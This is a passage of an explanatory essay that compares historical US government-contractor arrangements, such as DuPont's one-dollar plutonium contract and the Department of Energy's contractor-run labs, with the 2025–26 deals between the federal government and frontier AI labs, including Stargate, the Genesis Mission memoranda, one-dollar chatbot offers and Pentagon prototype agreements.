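# Historical Government-Contractor Models as Precedents for Lab-Led National AI

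## What is a government-contractor model, and how can two be compared?

A government-contractor model is an established way for a state to have a private organization do public work. Its terms cover who provides the money, who runs the site, who owns the results, and how either side can end the arrangement. The United States has used such models for much of its large technical work since the Second World War, from producing plutonium to building fighter aircraft. Artificial intelligence has revived interest in them. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the "frontier labs", train the most capable general AI models, and since 2025 the federal government has bought from them, hosted them and at times restrained them.

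A state that wants something only private organizations can build can get it in several ways. It can buy the finished product and leave the making to the seller. It can fund the work itself, including the failures, and claim a say in it. It can regulate, setting conditions by law while leaving money and ownership in private hands. Or it can take over the plant or the whole company. Most real cases combine these approaches. The US Department of Energy owns its national laboratories, pays for nearly everything in them, and hires universities and companies to run them. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* describes the department's looser partnerships for the Genesis Mission, its program for using AI in science.

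Labels like "buy" and "fund" are too coarse for comparing arrangements. Two contracts to buy the same thing can leave a government with very different powers, and the difference is easiest to see when a job runs over its estimate.

### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose an agency hires a company to build a new kind of plant. Both sides expect it to cost $100 million, and they agree on $10 million of profit. The plant ends up costing $150 million.

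Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the agency pays $110 million whatever the work costs. The company spent $150 million, so it loses $40 million. If it had finished for $80 million, it would have made $30 million. *Subpart 16.2* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main procurement rulebook, describes this type of contract as placing "maximum risk" on the contractor and giving it the maximum incentive to control costs.

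Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the agency repays all allowed costs and adds a fee set in advance. The agency pays $160 million, and the company earns the same $10 million it would have earned had the job cost $80 million. The regulation's *16.306 Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts* (2026) states that this gives the contractor "only a minimum incentive to control costs." The advantage of this type of contract is that companies will accept work too risky to price.

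Two variants are useful for comparison. In a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract, the fee falls as costs rise, by a negotiated share of the increase, which the table assumes is 20 percent. A fee that grows as a percentage of actual cost is illegal because it rewards the contractor for spending more, as the last column shows.

| Contract type | Agency pays | Company's profit or loss | Company's gain from each dollar it saves |
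|---|---|---|---|
| Firm fixed price | $110 million | −$40 million | $1.00 |
| Cost plus incentive fee (20 percent share) | $150 million | $0 | $0.20 |
| Cost plus fixed fee | $160 million | +$10 million | $0 |
| Cost plus 10 percent of actual cost (illegal) | $165 million | +$15 million | −$0.10 |

Congress caps the fixed fee at 15 percent of the estimated cost for research and development and 10 percent for most other work, according to *15.404-4 Profit* (2026). Because the cap is based on the estimate, an overrun does not raise it. The estimate also sets a ceiling on spending, and beyond it the company spends at its own risk unless the contracting officer, the official who handles the contract for the government, approves more. When spending reaches $100 million, the agency has to choose between paying more and stopping with a half-built plant. That choice gives the agency strong formal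 power, but it may be hard to use if the agency has no other supplier.

A contract also affects safety and quality. A company that is losing money on a fixed price has a motive to skimp on testing or materials. Ramey made this argument in *Economy in Government Contracting* in about 1964, when he was a commissioner of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that inherited the wartime bomb program. He granted that a fixed fee gives a contractor no profit motive to save money, but replied that it gives no reason to compromise safety either. Ramey was defending his own agency's habits, but his examples support both kinds of contract. The commission once bought pipe for a large reactor at a fixed price, then found that the industry's production process needed further development. The resulting changes would have been easier to make under a cost-type contract. For submarine reactor cores,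 which manufacturers made repeatedly, competitive fixed-price bidding helped cut the price to about a third of what the commission had first paid, though Ramey credited experience and larger volumes with part of the drop. Fixed prices seem to work best for things that manufacturers already know how to make.

Current federal policy favors fixed-price contracts but keeps roughly that exception. *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), Executive Order 14402 of April 30, makes fixed-price contracts the default. Agency heads must approve large departures from it, above $100 million at the Pentagon, but research and the pre-production development of major systems don't need that approval. The rewritten *Part 16* of the procurement rules also forbids cost-reimbursement contracts for commercial products and services. Agencies are applying the rewrite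 through temporary deviations while formal rulemaking continues, according to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026). A lab that sells an agency the same service it sells everyone else will therefore ordinarily work for a fixed price, but a lab hired to develop something new could get a cost-type contract.

The payment method also affects oversight, because an agency that repays costs has to check them. Ramey said his commission reserved the right to approve program objectives, most subcontracts above $10,000 and salaries above $25,000, and kept a say over the contractor's accounting systems. It had field offices at the sites, with staff matched to the contractor's managers. A buyer paying a fixed price has much less need to examine how the work is done and, unless it negotiates access separately, much less right to do so.

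### Ownership, liability and lighter agreements

Ramey's commission paid the running costs of sites it already owned. Under this arrangement, called government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO), the state owns the site and equipment, and a company or university supplies the managers and staff. About 7,000 of the roughly 135,000 people working directly in the atomic program in Ramey's day were federal employees. He said the government decided "what" and the contractor "how," and he compared their relationship to that of a board of directors and its manager. The Energy Department still works this way. In *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, its Office of Science traces the form to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, and explains that the government sets research objectives and controls security, safety and spending while the contractor handles daily operations.

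Ownership of a facility does not determine ownership of the ideas developed there. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 and later presidential directives, a contractor can usually keep the patent on an invention it makes with federal money, and the government receives a free license to use the invention. Rights in technical data and software depend mostly on who paid for development. The Pentagon generally gets unlimited rights to use and share material developed entirely with federal money, narrower rights if the funding was mixed, and still narrower rights if it was private. For commercial software, the government normally gets the same license as other customers. A company therefore keeps far more rights when it develops a product with its own money and then sells it to the government than when it develops the product on a federal contract.

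A prudent company might refuse work whose potential losses far exceed any fee it could earn. If the invented plant exploded and its neighbors claimed $1 billion, a $10 million profit would cover only 1 percent of the claims. An indemnity is a promise by one party, here usually the government, to cover the other's losses or legal liability. Congress provided for indemnities to nuclear contractors in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. An indemnity makes companies more willing to take the work, but it also removes some of their financial incentive to be careful, so the government has more reason to inspect what they do.

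Two other instruments fall outside ordinary procurement. The first, an other transaction agreement, is a binding federal agreement that is exempt from most of the usual rules, and agencies often use it for prototypes. The Pentagon can use these agreements for research, prototypes and production of successful prototypes. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the Pentagon's commitments for prototypes and production under them grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. Negotiators write the terms from scratch, which attracts companies that dislike federal accounting requirements but can leave the government with less information about what the work costs. Of the 18 weapon programs that GAO examined, ten planned to return to standard contracts for production, and officials cited better insight into costs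 as one reason.

A memorandum of understanding is even less binding. It is a signed statement of intended cooperation that usually creates no duty to pay or deliver. Under the definition that the standards agency NIST lists for *Memorandum of Understanding or Agreement*, the parties also do not rely on each other to carry anything out. A memorandum may be followed by a large commitment or by nothing, and headlines about a new "partnership" rarely make clear which.

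### Control and accountability

Control and accountability can each exist without the other, though people arguing about contractors often conflate them. Control is the power to decide what is built, how it is used and when work stops. Accountability is the duty to explain decisions to someone who can inspect, punish or replace the decision-maker.

Other transaction agreements give officials more discretion but leave outsiders fewer ways to check their decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) notes that the agreements' exemptions give the Pentagon more freedom over how it structures, negotiates and awards a deal, but also remove rules meant to promote transparency, accountability and competition. For instance, GAO and the courts have more limited power to hear a losing bidder's protest than they would with an ordinary contract, and that power is split among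 more courts.

Conversely, a court can punish a company for violating a consent decree yet have no say in what the company's engineers work on next. A consent decree is a court-approved settlement that binds a company's future conduct without a trial verdict.

Calling a contractor "accountable" is not very useful without saying to whom. A company may owe explanations to the agency that hired it, to its shareholders and to a court, and each wants to know something different. The agency must also answer to others, above all Congress. An agency can supervise its contractor closely with little public accountability if Congress cannot see what the agency is asking for.

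### The seven questions

The same seven questions can be put to a wartime plutonium plant and to a software license.

1. Who pays? A government that supplies most of the money can stop the work by withholding it, while a company with other customers can carry on.
2. Who owns plant and product? An owner can bring in a new operator, whereas a customer who owns nothing has to bargain for continued access.
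3. Who decides what is built? A product designed for a wide market will fit the state's needs only as far as those needs overlap with other buyers'.
4. Who decides how it is used? A seller that keeps ownership can write limits into the license, and those limits may collide with what officials want to do.
5. Who bears losses? People take more care over costs and accidents that they will have to pay for themselves.
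6. Who may inspect? Nobody can enforce a term without some means of finding out whether the other side has kept it.
7. Who can leave or be replaced? When the contract is silent or the parties fall out, the side with an alternative has the stronger hand.

The answers constrain but don't fully determine one another. Public funding tends to come with inspection, as it did at the Atomic Energy Commission, and private funding tends to come with private ownership. But a government can pay for nearly all of a contractor's work and still be unable to replace it.

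### Four precedents, and the meaning of "lab-led"

In late 1942 the chemical company DuPont agreed to design, build and run the Manhattan Project's plutonium works, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. It worked on government-owned land at Hanford, in Washington State, and handed the site over to General Electric in 1946.

Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are privately run organizations that have a long-term relationship with a federal sponsor, special access to its information and limits on competing for other work. According to Gallo's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), they grew out of wartime laboratories, took their present name in 1967 and numbered 41 in February 2026.

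AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly, set up Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1925 as its research arm. Bell Labs was part of that monopoly until 1984, when AT&T gave up its local telephone companies under a consent decree.

Since the 1940s, the US military has bought most of its aircraft, missiles and other major weapons from private prime contractors. Today these include Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. A prime contractor is directly responsible to the government for a whole weapon or system and manages the subcontractors who supply the parts.

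In lab-led national AI, the present-day side of the comparison, private labs own and build the advanced AI on which a state's strategy depends, and the government acts as customer, host or overseer. The term excludes state ownership of the labs. It also excludes a single project under government direction, which is what some people mean by a "Manhattan Project" for AI. In *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, Daniel Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, doubts that the phrase fits, pointing out that AI's principal actors, intellectual property and investment are all in the private sector. The Manhattan Project as a whole was a state project, so it falls outside the definition. DuPont's role within it is a separate, narrower question, because the company had skills that the Army lacked and could bargain over the terms on which it provided them.

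## What did the US government and AI labs agree in 2025?

The US government and the frontier labs made several separate arrangements in 2025 rather than signing a single contract. Officials announced data centers alongside company executives, offered federal land, bought chatbots for a dollar and hired four labs to build military prototypes. Some of the documents they signed were binding and others were statements of goodwill, and the announced sums were often far larger than what the parties had promised to pay. Most of the money was private, and private companies own most of what is being built with it.

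### Stargate and the $500 billion

President Trump announced the Stargate Project on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office. Fortune (2025) reported that he appeared with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate was a new company that would build data centers for OpenAI. Its first shareholders were to be SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations.

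The new company "intends to invest" the $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion "immediately," but OpenAI did not disclose how much the shareholders had already put in. Elon Musk, who owned the rival lab xAI and was then working with the White House, wrote that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured." Altman replied that Musk was wrong and invited him to visit the first site, according to the Washington Examiner's *What to know about the Stargate AI infrastructure announcement*. Musk had a commercial motive for doubting a competitor's funding, but the venture did start slowly. In mid-2025 Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, said that Stargate had not formed yet. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the venture had not secured a single deal, as Asianet Newsable recounted.

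Trump told reporters that the government was "not putting up" any money for Stargate, according to Built In's *The Stargate Project*, but he offered help with electricity. He promised emergency declarations to speed construction and said Stargate could generate its own power, though MeriTalk noted that he gave no details. None of the announced terms gave the government shares, computing time or a say in what OpenAI would train.

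The joint company faltered, but construction continued without it. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* cited a report by The Information that the venture had hired no staff and was developing no data centers. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI had wanted to own its sites to avoid depending on outside cloud providers. The Decoder reported that OpenAI could not raise the financing and returned to Oracle and SoftBank for separate two-party deals.

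"Stargate" is now mainly a name for data centers that other companies build for OpenAI. Oracle owns the chips at a site under construction in New Mexico and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Vantage Data Centers is building a campus called Stargate Frontier in Shackelford County, Texas. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW...* (Thomas, 2026) reported in November that construction was well under way and that the state had just issued a permit for the campus's gas plant. Oracle said the same month that it had secured all the financing for its current round of building for OpenAI, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). The $500 billion figure was therefore a poor measure of the money in hand in January 2025, but companies are building the data centers even though the joint company failed.

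### Private data centers on federal land

The government's contribution is larger at a site in southern Ohio. In 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 of its properties as places where it could invite technology companies to build. One was the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. In March 2026 the department announced it was leasing land there to an affiliate of SB Energy, a SoftBank company. OpenAI signed on as the tenant in August.

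SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, and OpenAI will lease about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity for 20 years, according to OpenAI (2026). The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028. OpenAI will start paying only as SB Energy completes capacity, and plans to use revenue and investors' money. Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing equipment. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the site would hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The Energy Department is the landlord for part of the campus, and the rest is on private land.

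The department presents the project as costing the public nothing. Under the terms in the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio* (2026), SB Energy will pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines and for a faster cleanup of the old plant. The government nevertheless gave the project things that a private landlord could not:

- It brought in foreign money. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) counts $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for gas-fired power, which the administration obtained as part of a trade agreement.
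- It gave the campus a place in a federal program that coordinates environmental reviews and publishes deadlines for them, as the Permitting Council (2026) announced in June. The program does not waive any environmental law.

Local government may give up some revenue too. Pike County (2026) proposed terms in November that would exempt each data center building from property tax for 15 years. In exchange, the county, its schools and other local bodies would receive about $1.5 billion if all 17 planned buildings go up. The parties had not yet reached a definitive agreement.

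If OpenAI fails to pay its rent, much of the loss could fall on Nvidia. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* explains Nvidia's guarantee, which covers the land, power and buildings for roughly the first half of the capacity. Suppose Nvidia has guaranteed a lease value of $10 billion for one group of buildings. If OpenAI defaults and a replacement tenant signs a lease worth $6 billion, Nvidia would owe the $4 billion difference. Nvidia's total exposure is capped at $105 billion, a figure that press reports sometimes mistook for planned spending. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for any payment, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

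Nvidia's guarantee resembles the indemnities the government gave nuclear contractors, but it comes from a supplier with chips to sell and covers unpaid rent, not accidents. The published terms do not commit the federal government to cover a default. In November 2026, SoftBank had to absorb a $3.7 billion loss elsewhere in the AI build-out from canceling gas turbine orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders*.

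### Shared supercomputers

At the national laboratories, the government supplies land and, in one arrangement, a computer to run an AI company's models. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes installing the company's reasoning models on Venado, a government-owned supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists at all three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the system. This means OpenAI does not have to build a secure computing site or the laboratories train a frontier model.

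In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a different kind of deal for several new computers. Nvidia and Oracle would build Solstice, a system with 100,000 Nvidia processors, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The chipmaker AMD and its partners would build two more, Lux and Discovery, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, under a partnership worth about $1 billion in public and private money. A department official told Reuters that at Oak Ridge the government would host the computers, the companies would supply them and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power. The announcements did not give a full breakdown of costs, ownership or computing hours.

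The department gets computing power sooner and spends less of its own money, and the companies get sites that already have electricity, cooling and expert staff. But a company that supplies the capital gets part of the machine's time, and the laboratory has to negotiate for more. If the government owned the machine outright, it could give all of that time to public research.

### Genesis and its 24 memoranda

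These computers are part of the foundation for the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. He directed the energy secretary to combine federal supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories into one research platform. The department's 17 national laboratories are to take part. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* sets a goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The order made the work dependent on funding from Congress and left the ownership and licensing of inventions to policies the department had yet to write.

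On December 18 the Department of Energy announced "agreements with 24 organizations," including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with chipmakers, cloud companies and several startups. The agreements were only memoranda of understanding. Some signatories already had projects with the department, but others had only answered its request for information. Radical AI, a New York startup, had no active project, though its chief executive told FedScoop that the company had negotiated changes to its memorandum to suit its automated laboratory (*Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*).

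According to OpenAI, its memorandum sets up a framework for sharing information and coordinating work, and leaves the scope of any project to later agreements. Those agreements would presumably also have to settle money, ownership and liability. As of that December, the department had $320 million of its own to spend on the mission, according to FedScoop.

Under Genesis, companies don't only deliver what an agency pays for, as in an ordinary contract, but also give the government resources in the hope of earning money later. In July, Host (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* that Google's public-sector arm was contributing $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the small units of text by which companies bill for the use of a model. Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks, called the approach refreshing and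 told Host that companies invest first and "then the revenue will flow."

Companies have good reasons to make such contributions. A credit costs the issuing company less than its face value because the list price includes a profit. Scientists who build their work around one company's model may keep paying for it, and they also show the company where the model fails. OpenAI and the national laboratories had earlier brought together more than 1,000 scientists at nine sites, more specialists than most companies could hire to test a product. The scientists tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and gave structured feedback.

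The department gains tools that it might not have been able to afford, and it keeps control of its laboratories and data. But a donor chooses what to give and can stop giving. Contributions also weaken congressional oversight, which works largely by limiting what agencies may spend. An agency that accepts $40 million in credits does not need a $40 million appropriation, though Congress can still ask how it uses the credits.

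### Chatbots for a dollar

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced that OpenAI would provide the business version of ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the price for Claude and extended its offer to Congress and the courts. Google then offered a government version of its Gemini model for 47 cents per agency, and in September xAI offered its Grok model for 42 cents per agency for 18 months.

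These were real purchases, but the price covered almost none of the cost of serving thousands of employees. The labs paid the rest to win customers. An agency on such a deal rents access to a finished product, while the lab or its suppliers own the model, the servers and any improvements. The agency has little bargaining power over the product because it pays only a dollar.

Agencies that accept the low price could still face high costs later. None of the labs promised to renew at a dollar, and by the time the offer ends, an agency may have trained its staff and rebuilt its procedures around one product. Competition limits that risk, since four labs made nearly the same offer within two months. An agency can switch more easily if it tries several of the products and keeps its records in portable formats.

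### The Pentagon's prototype agreements

The Pentagon was the customer that agreed to pay the labs substantial sums for new work. Rock-Torcivia (2025) reported in *OpenAI given $200 million contract with Department of Defense* that the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award on June 16, 2025, with completion expected by July 2026. Awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI followed in July, also worth up to $200 million each. In its notice of OpenAI's award, the Pentagon described a fixed-amount other transaction agreement for prototypes and committed just under $2 million at signing, about 1 percent of the $200 million ceiling.

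The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of documents from the July agreements and later amendments, many of which the government heavily redacted. The labs agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making." Their uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting." The prototypes later became the basis for AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

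All four agreements also set up a two-way exchange of information:

| What the Pentagon could share with the labs | What the labs agreed to provide |
|---|---|
| Data for testing models on military tasks | Access to their best language models |
| Briefings on operational missions and threats | Briefings on model performance and likely future uses |
| Plans and strategies for adopting AI | Feedback on those strategies |

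Google would also brief officials on how US adversaries use AI and lead seminars on "responsible AI." Engineers and policy experts from every lab would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. The Pentagon hoped the exchange would allow "iterative refinement" of the frontier models themselves for tasks such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. It was therefore paying for some influence over the labs' main products as well as for custom tools.

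The labs gained influence too. A company that comments on the Pentagon's AI strategy helps write the plan under which the Pentagon will buy AI. It also learns about missions and needs that competitors outside the program do not know about. Federally funded research centers accept limits on competing for other work in exchange for similar access, but The Intercept reported no such limits in the labs' agreements. Still, there is a reasonable case for the arrangement, because officials need to know what the next models will be able to do, and in 2025 few people outside the labs could tell them.

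The same problem arises with risk. The agreements called for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises," in which the labs would predict what dangers their coming models might pose. The reason given in the contracts is that the labs have advanced forecasting skills and a clear view of the next wave of AI development. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. In her view, the labs' forecasts have had little evidence behind them and emphasize risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She would prefer independent assessments. A developer's forecast could still be useful as one piece of evidence, because the developer sees a model months before anyone else does. Relying on it becomes risky when the Pentagon has no independent forecast to compare it with.

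It is unclear who owns the prototypes. Under an other transaction agreement, ownership depends on what each lab negotiated, and The Intercept's account does not describe an ownership clause. The labs own the underlying models, which existed before the agreements. Even if the Pentagon owned all the code in a prototype, it would probably still need a license for the model the prototype runs on.

### Part-ownership: the case of Intel

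The US government took no ownership stake in any frontier lab in 2025, but it did take one in the chipmaker Intel. In August it agreed to buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or about 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. The government funded the purchase with money it had already awarded Intel: $5.7 billion in unpaid grants and $3.2 billion for a program to make secure chips for the military.

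The government's stake in Intel gave taxpayers a share of any gains but little control. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A Pentagon official with a $200 million prototype agreement could have more say over a lab's next project than the Commerce Department, which holds the shares, has over Intel's next chip. In July 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI might also give the government a stake.

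### The seven questions in 2025 practice

The table covers the arrangements with the labs and their data centers. Some answers describe the 2026 Portsmouth lease, which grew out of the 2025 list of federal sites.

| Question | Stargate and federal sites | Genesis and shared computers | Subscriptions | Pentagon prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Private companies, plus Japanese funding for power | Both sides | Agencies pay about $1; labs cover the rest | The Pentagon, up to a ceiling |
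| Who owns plant and product? | Companies own the plant; the government owns some land | The government owns the laboratories; labs own their models | Labs and their suppliers | Labs own the models; prototype rights are unclear |
| Who decides what is built? | Companies, if they get permits | The Energy Department sets goals; companies choose what to offer | Labs | The Pentagon, with the labs' advice |
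| Who decides how it is used? | OpenAI | Both sides, project by project | Agencies, within the labs' terms | Both sides, by negotiation |
| Who bears losses? | Developers, lenders and Nvidia | Each side, on what it puts in | Labs | Labs, if costs exceed the fixed payment |
| Who may inspect? | Permitting agencies | The Energy Department, at its own sites | Agencies see only the service | The Pentagon, largely through briefings |
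| Who can leave or be replaced? | OpenAI has a 20-year lease | Either side, until it signs a project agreement | Either side, when the term ends | The Pentagon has four suppliers |

The government has little financial power over the labs as a whole. The Pentagon could pay the labs at most $800 million in total under its four agreements, while the chips for one campus in Ohio may cost hundreds of billions. Withholding all of the Pentagon's money could stop the prototypes, but the labs would go on training frontier models.

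Officials have more influence over data centers, much of it outside Washington. Texas had to approve the gas plant for Stargate Frontier, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing all data center permits. After Democrats promised to curb construction and won both houses of Congress in November 2026, OpenAI pledged to publish its building plans, cover its electricity costs and stop asking local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* that the company also asked lawmakers to make some of these practices mandatory for the industry. Voters and permitting boards can hold a company to account for noise, water and power bills, but they have no comparable way to find out what it is training.

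The least settled issue in the Pentagon agreements was who controlled how the AI was used. When OpenAI won its award in June 2025, it said that all uses had to comply with its policies, which then barred customers from using its services to develop or use weapons. Yet the award covered prototypes for "warfighting" as well as office work. The parties could leave that tension unresolved while they were only building prototypes. It became public in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to extend its work to classified networks without limits on domestic spying and autonomous weapons.

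All the 2025 deals gave the government few inspection rights, as is usually the case when the buyer does not reimburse the seller's costs. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the standards agency NIST test their models, but that agreement was separate from the purchases. Under the 2025 deals, officials learned about future models mainly from the companies selling them.

The government could at least change suppliers. It had hired four labs for similar military work, so when Anthropic refused the new terms, the Pentagon quickly signed with the other three. But the labs could also leave, because the published terms don't require them to keep serving the government after an agreement ends. A lab that left would take its models with it.

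## How did DuPont work for the Manhattan Project?

When DuPont left the Manhattan Project in 1946, the government kept the land, the reactors, the plutonium and the patents, and another company took over the plant. DuPont had asked for some of these terms. It had not wanted the job, and its executives bargained for protection rather than reward.

### Recruiting a reluctant company

In 1942 physicists at the University of Chicago were working out how to make plutonium, an artificial element that could fuel a bomb. They planned to produce it in a nuclear reactor, which they called a pile, and needed someone to build the factory. The Army had chosen one engineering firm, Stone and Webster, to build the whole bomb program. By October the work had become too scattered and too technical for a single company, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official 1945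 account. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, picked DuPont for the plutonium plant.

DuPont learned in stages what it was working on. The Army, the university and the company later agreed on an account of the sequence, which is available as the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum Construction* (1943). In August and September 1942, DuPont lent Chicago some chemical engineers, knowing only that the work was "of great military importance." On October 3 it agreed to help design a small chemical separation plant, still without knowing where the material would come from or what it was for. The government did not explain the project until November, when it asked whether a full-size plant was feasible. DuPont's people spent three days in Chicago and reported "obvious grave difficulties but no apparent fatal obstacles."

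The company then suggested that the government compare plutonium with two other routes to a bomb before committing itself. A committee of five, including three DuPont employees on loan, did so in six days. Groves hoped the seats would draw the company further in, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. DuPont was looking for reasons to stay out, whereas a likely contractor with most of the seats would normally favor going ahead. After the committee reported, the government asked DuPont again. The company repeated that it was reluctant but signed on December 21.

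DuPont was reluctant for several reasons. Its expertise was in chemistry, and no American industrial company had worked in nuclear physics. It already had about as much war work as it could handle. An accident could also be enormous. If the cooling water stopped for a few seconds and every safety device failed, the water inside a pile would start to boil within three seconds, and burning uranium could then release a cloud of radioactive smoke. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, called the conceivable losses "appalling" and "cataclysmic" in recollections gathered in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*.

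Carpenter also worried about DuPont's reputation. The company had made 40 percent of the gunpowder the Allies used in the First World War, at a large profit, and critics afterward called companies like it "merchants of death." Some accused it of trying to stir up the war to make money. Carpenter thought the charge baseless but expected to hear it again if DuPont profited from a new weapon.

Groves appealed to authority rather than money, telling the company that the president, the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff all personally considered the work to be of the utmost importance. Crawford Greenewalt, a DuPont chemical engineer who became its link with Chicago, recalled that after the president's assurance it was "a question of patriotic duty." Groves's memoir, excerpted on the blog Isegoria, describes a board meeting at which the directors were asked not to look at papers lying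 face down on the table. Carpenter then told them that the executive committee recommended taking the contract. The directors were legally responsible for the company's money and had little information on which to base their decision, so the protections in the contract became more important.

### A fee of one dollar

The agreement of December 21 was a letter contract, a short document that lets work begin before the parties settle the full terms. DuPont worked under it for about nine months. The final cost-plus-fixed-fee contract set the fee at $1.00. The government repaid all of DuPont's costs, either directly or through allowances for overhead. Certified public accountants audited the allowances, and DuPont had to return any unspent money, which left little room to hide a profit in them.

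These terms gave DuPont no financial motive to save money, and the parties accepted this openly. DuPont had estimated the costs before it finished the designs and offered the estimates only as rough figures. In the memorandum, it recorded its understanding that speed, assurance of production and safety came first, while cost was "secondary, though never to be left out of consideration." With no money at stake, the company's effort depended on the war and on the reputation that Carpenter wanted to protect. DuPont could afford these terms because it made its money elsewhere, especially from nylon, whereas a company that depended on government work could not have offered them.

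Carpenter had wanted no fee, and Groves explained that the dollar was there "for purely legal reasons." In Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025), a second excerpt from the memoir, Groves says the government paid the whole dollar soon after Japan's surrender. Its auditors then objected that the contract's stated term had not run out and asked DuPont to return 33 cents, which the company's officers found very funny. TIME gave a later date, reporting in 1950 that DuPont had collected its dollar only the month before because closing the contract took so long. The auditors' objection shows that they applied ordinary rules even to a project that the government had kept from most of Congress.

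The most valuable term for DuPont was protection against losses. Groves gave two reasons why the company could not buy insurance instead. First, insurers share large risks with other insurers, and each of them would have needed to know about a secret project. Second, nobody could estimate how likely an accident was, how far the damage would spread or when injuries would appear. Groves and his staff kept in mind the workers who had painted luminous watch dials during the First World War and fell ill only years later.

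The government therefore took on the risk. It set up a special fund to cover claims from anything less than a major catastrophe, and gave DuPont control of it so that money would still be available many years later. A government official had to approve each claim before payment. At DuPont's request, Vannevar Bush, who headed the wartime research office, wrote to President Roosevelt explaining why the United States was assuming responsibility for the unusual hazards. Roosevelt initialed his approval, and the company kept a copy.

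This indemnity covered mistakes as well as bad luck. In the memorandum, DuPont promised to work as safely as its judgment allowed, but it accepted no responsibility for the results of that judgment or for what its employees on the project did or failed to do. The government agreed to "hold the Contractor harmless." The government also indemnified the University of Chicago, according to the Department of Energy's *Authority Review Metal Fabrication Contractor Sites*. People who lived near Hanford later tested these promises in court.

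DuPont's handling of uranium suggests it had other reasons to be careful. Outside factories shaped the metal into short cylinders called slugs, and secrecy prevented DuPont from explaining the dangers until it had placed its orders. According to DuPont's *The Metal Fabrication Program* (1945), its lawyers concluded that this made the company legally and morally responsible for the factories' workers. DuPont asked Chicago for safety advice before the work began. It told the factories they could charge masks, medical examinations and, where necessary, ventilation to the project. At one Detroit plant, it added a dust collector to recover metal and keep uranium dust out of the city's air. Nobody lost money by being careful, which is the advantage Ramey later claimed for cost-type contracts. The account is DuPont's own, however, and covers only injuries that doctors could detect by 1945.

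### Patents as a means of control

In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt ordered officials to control the bomb project through patents as far as possible. A patent's owner can decide who uses the invention, so the government could collect the patents and keep control over atomic energy even after its contractors returned to private business.

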